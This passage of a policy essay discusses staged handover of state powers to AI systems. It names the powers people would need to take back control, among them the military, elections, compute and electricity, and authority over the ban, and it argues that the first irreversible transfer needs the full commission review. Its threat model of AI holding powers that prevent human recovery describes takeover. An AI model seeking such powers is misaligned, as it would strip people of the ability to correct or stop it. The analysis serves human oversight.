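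People would need certain powers to take back all the others. These include command of the army and police, control of elections, control of the computers and electricity that the AI systems depend on, and the authority to change the ban itself. Once AI systems hold enough of these powers to prevent people from recovering them, the stages are no longer reversible, even if the arrangement is still legally a trial. A drafter can't know exactly how much is enough, so it would be safer to treat a transfer of any one of these powers as succession.

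The time between stages matters too. Amodei's proposals included a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers could use powerful new models to build more advanced ones, which Andrew Yoon of the safety group CivAI called "too fast". A government would need much longer to evaluate an AI-run ministry, because problems might not appear until a recession or epidemic. In an essay described by Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that approving models case by case will fail because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. They expect companies to continue acting dangerously, but with official approval. Stages could also lead to official approval of dangerous transfers if officials treated each success as a reason to skip the inquiry before the next one.

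The earlier stages test AI systems that people can still switch off, so they can't settle whether an irreversible stage is safe. The vote on the first irreversible transfer should therefore require the same commission report and majority as lifting the whole ban, however well the earlier stages have gone.
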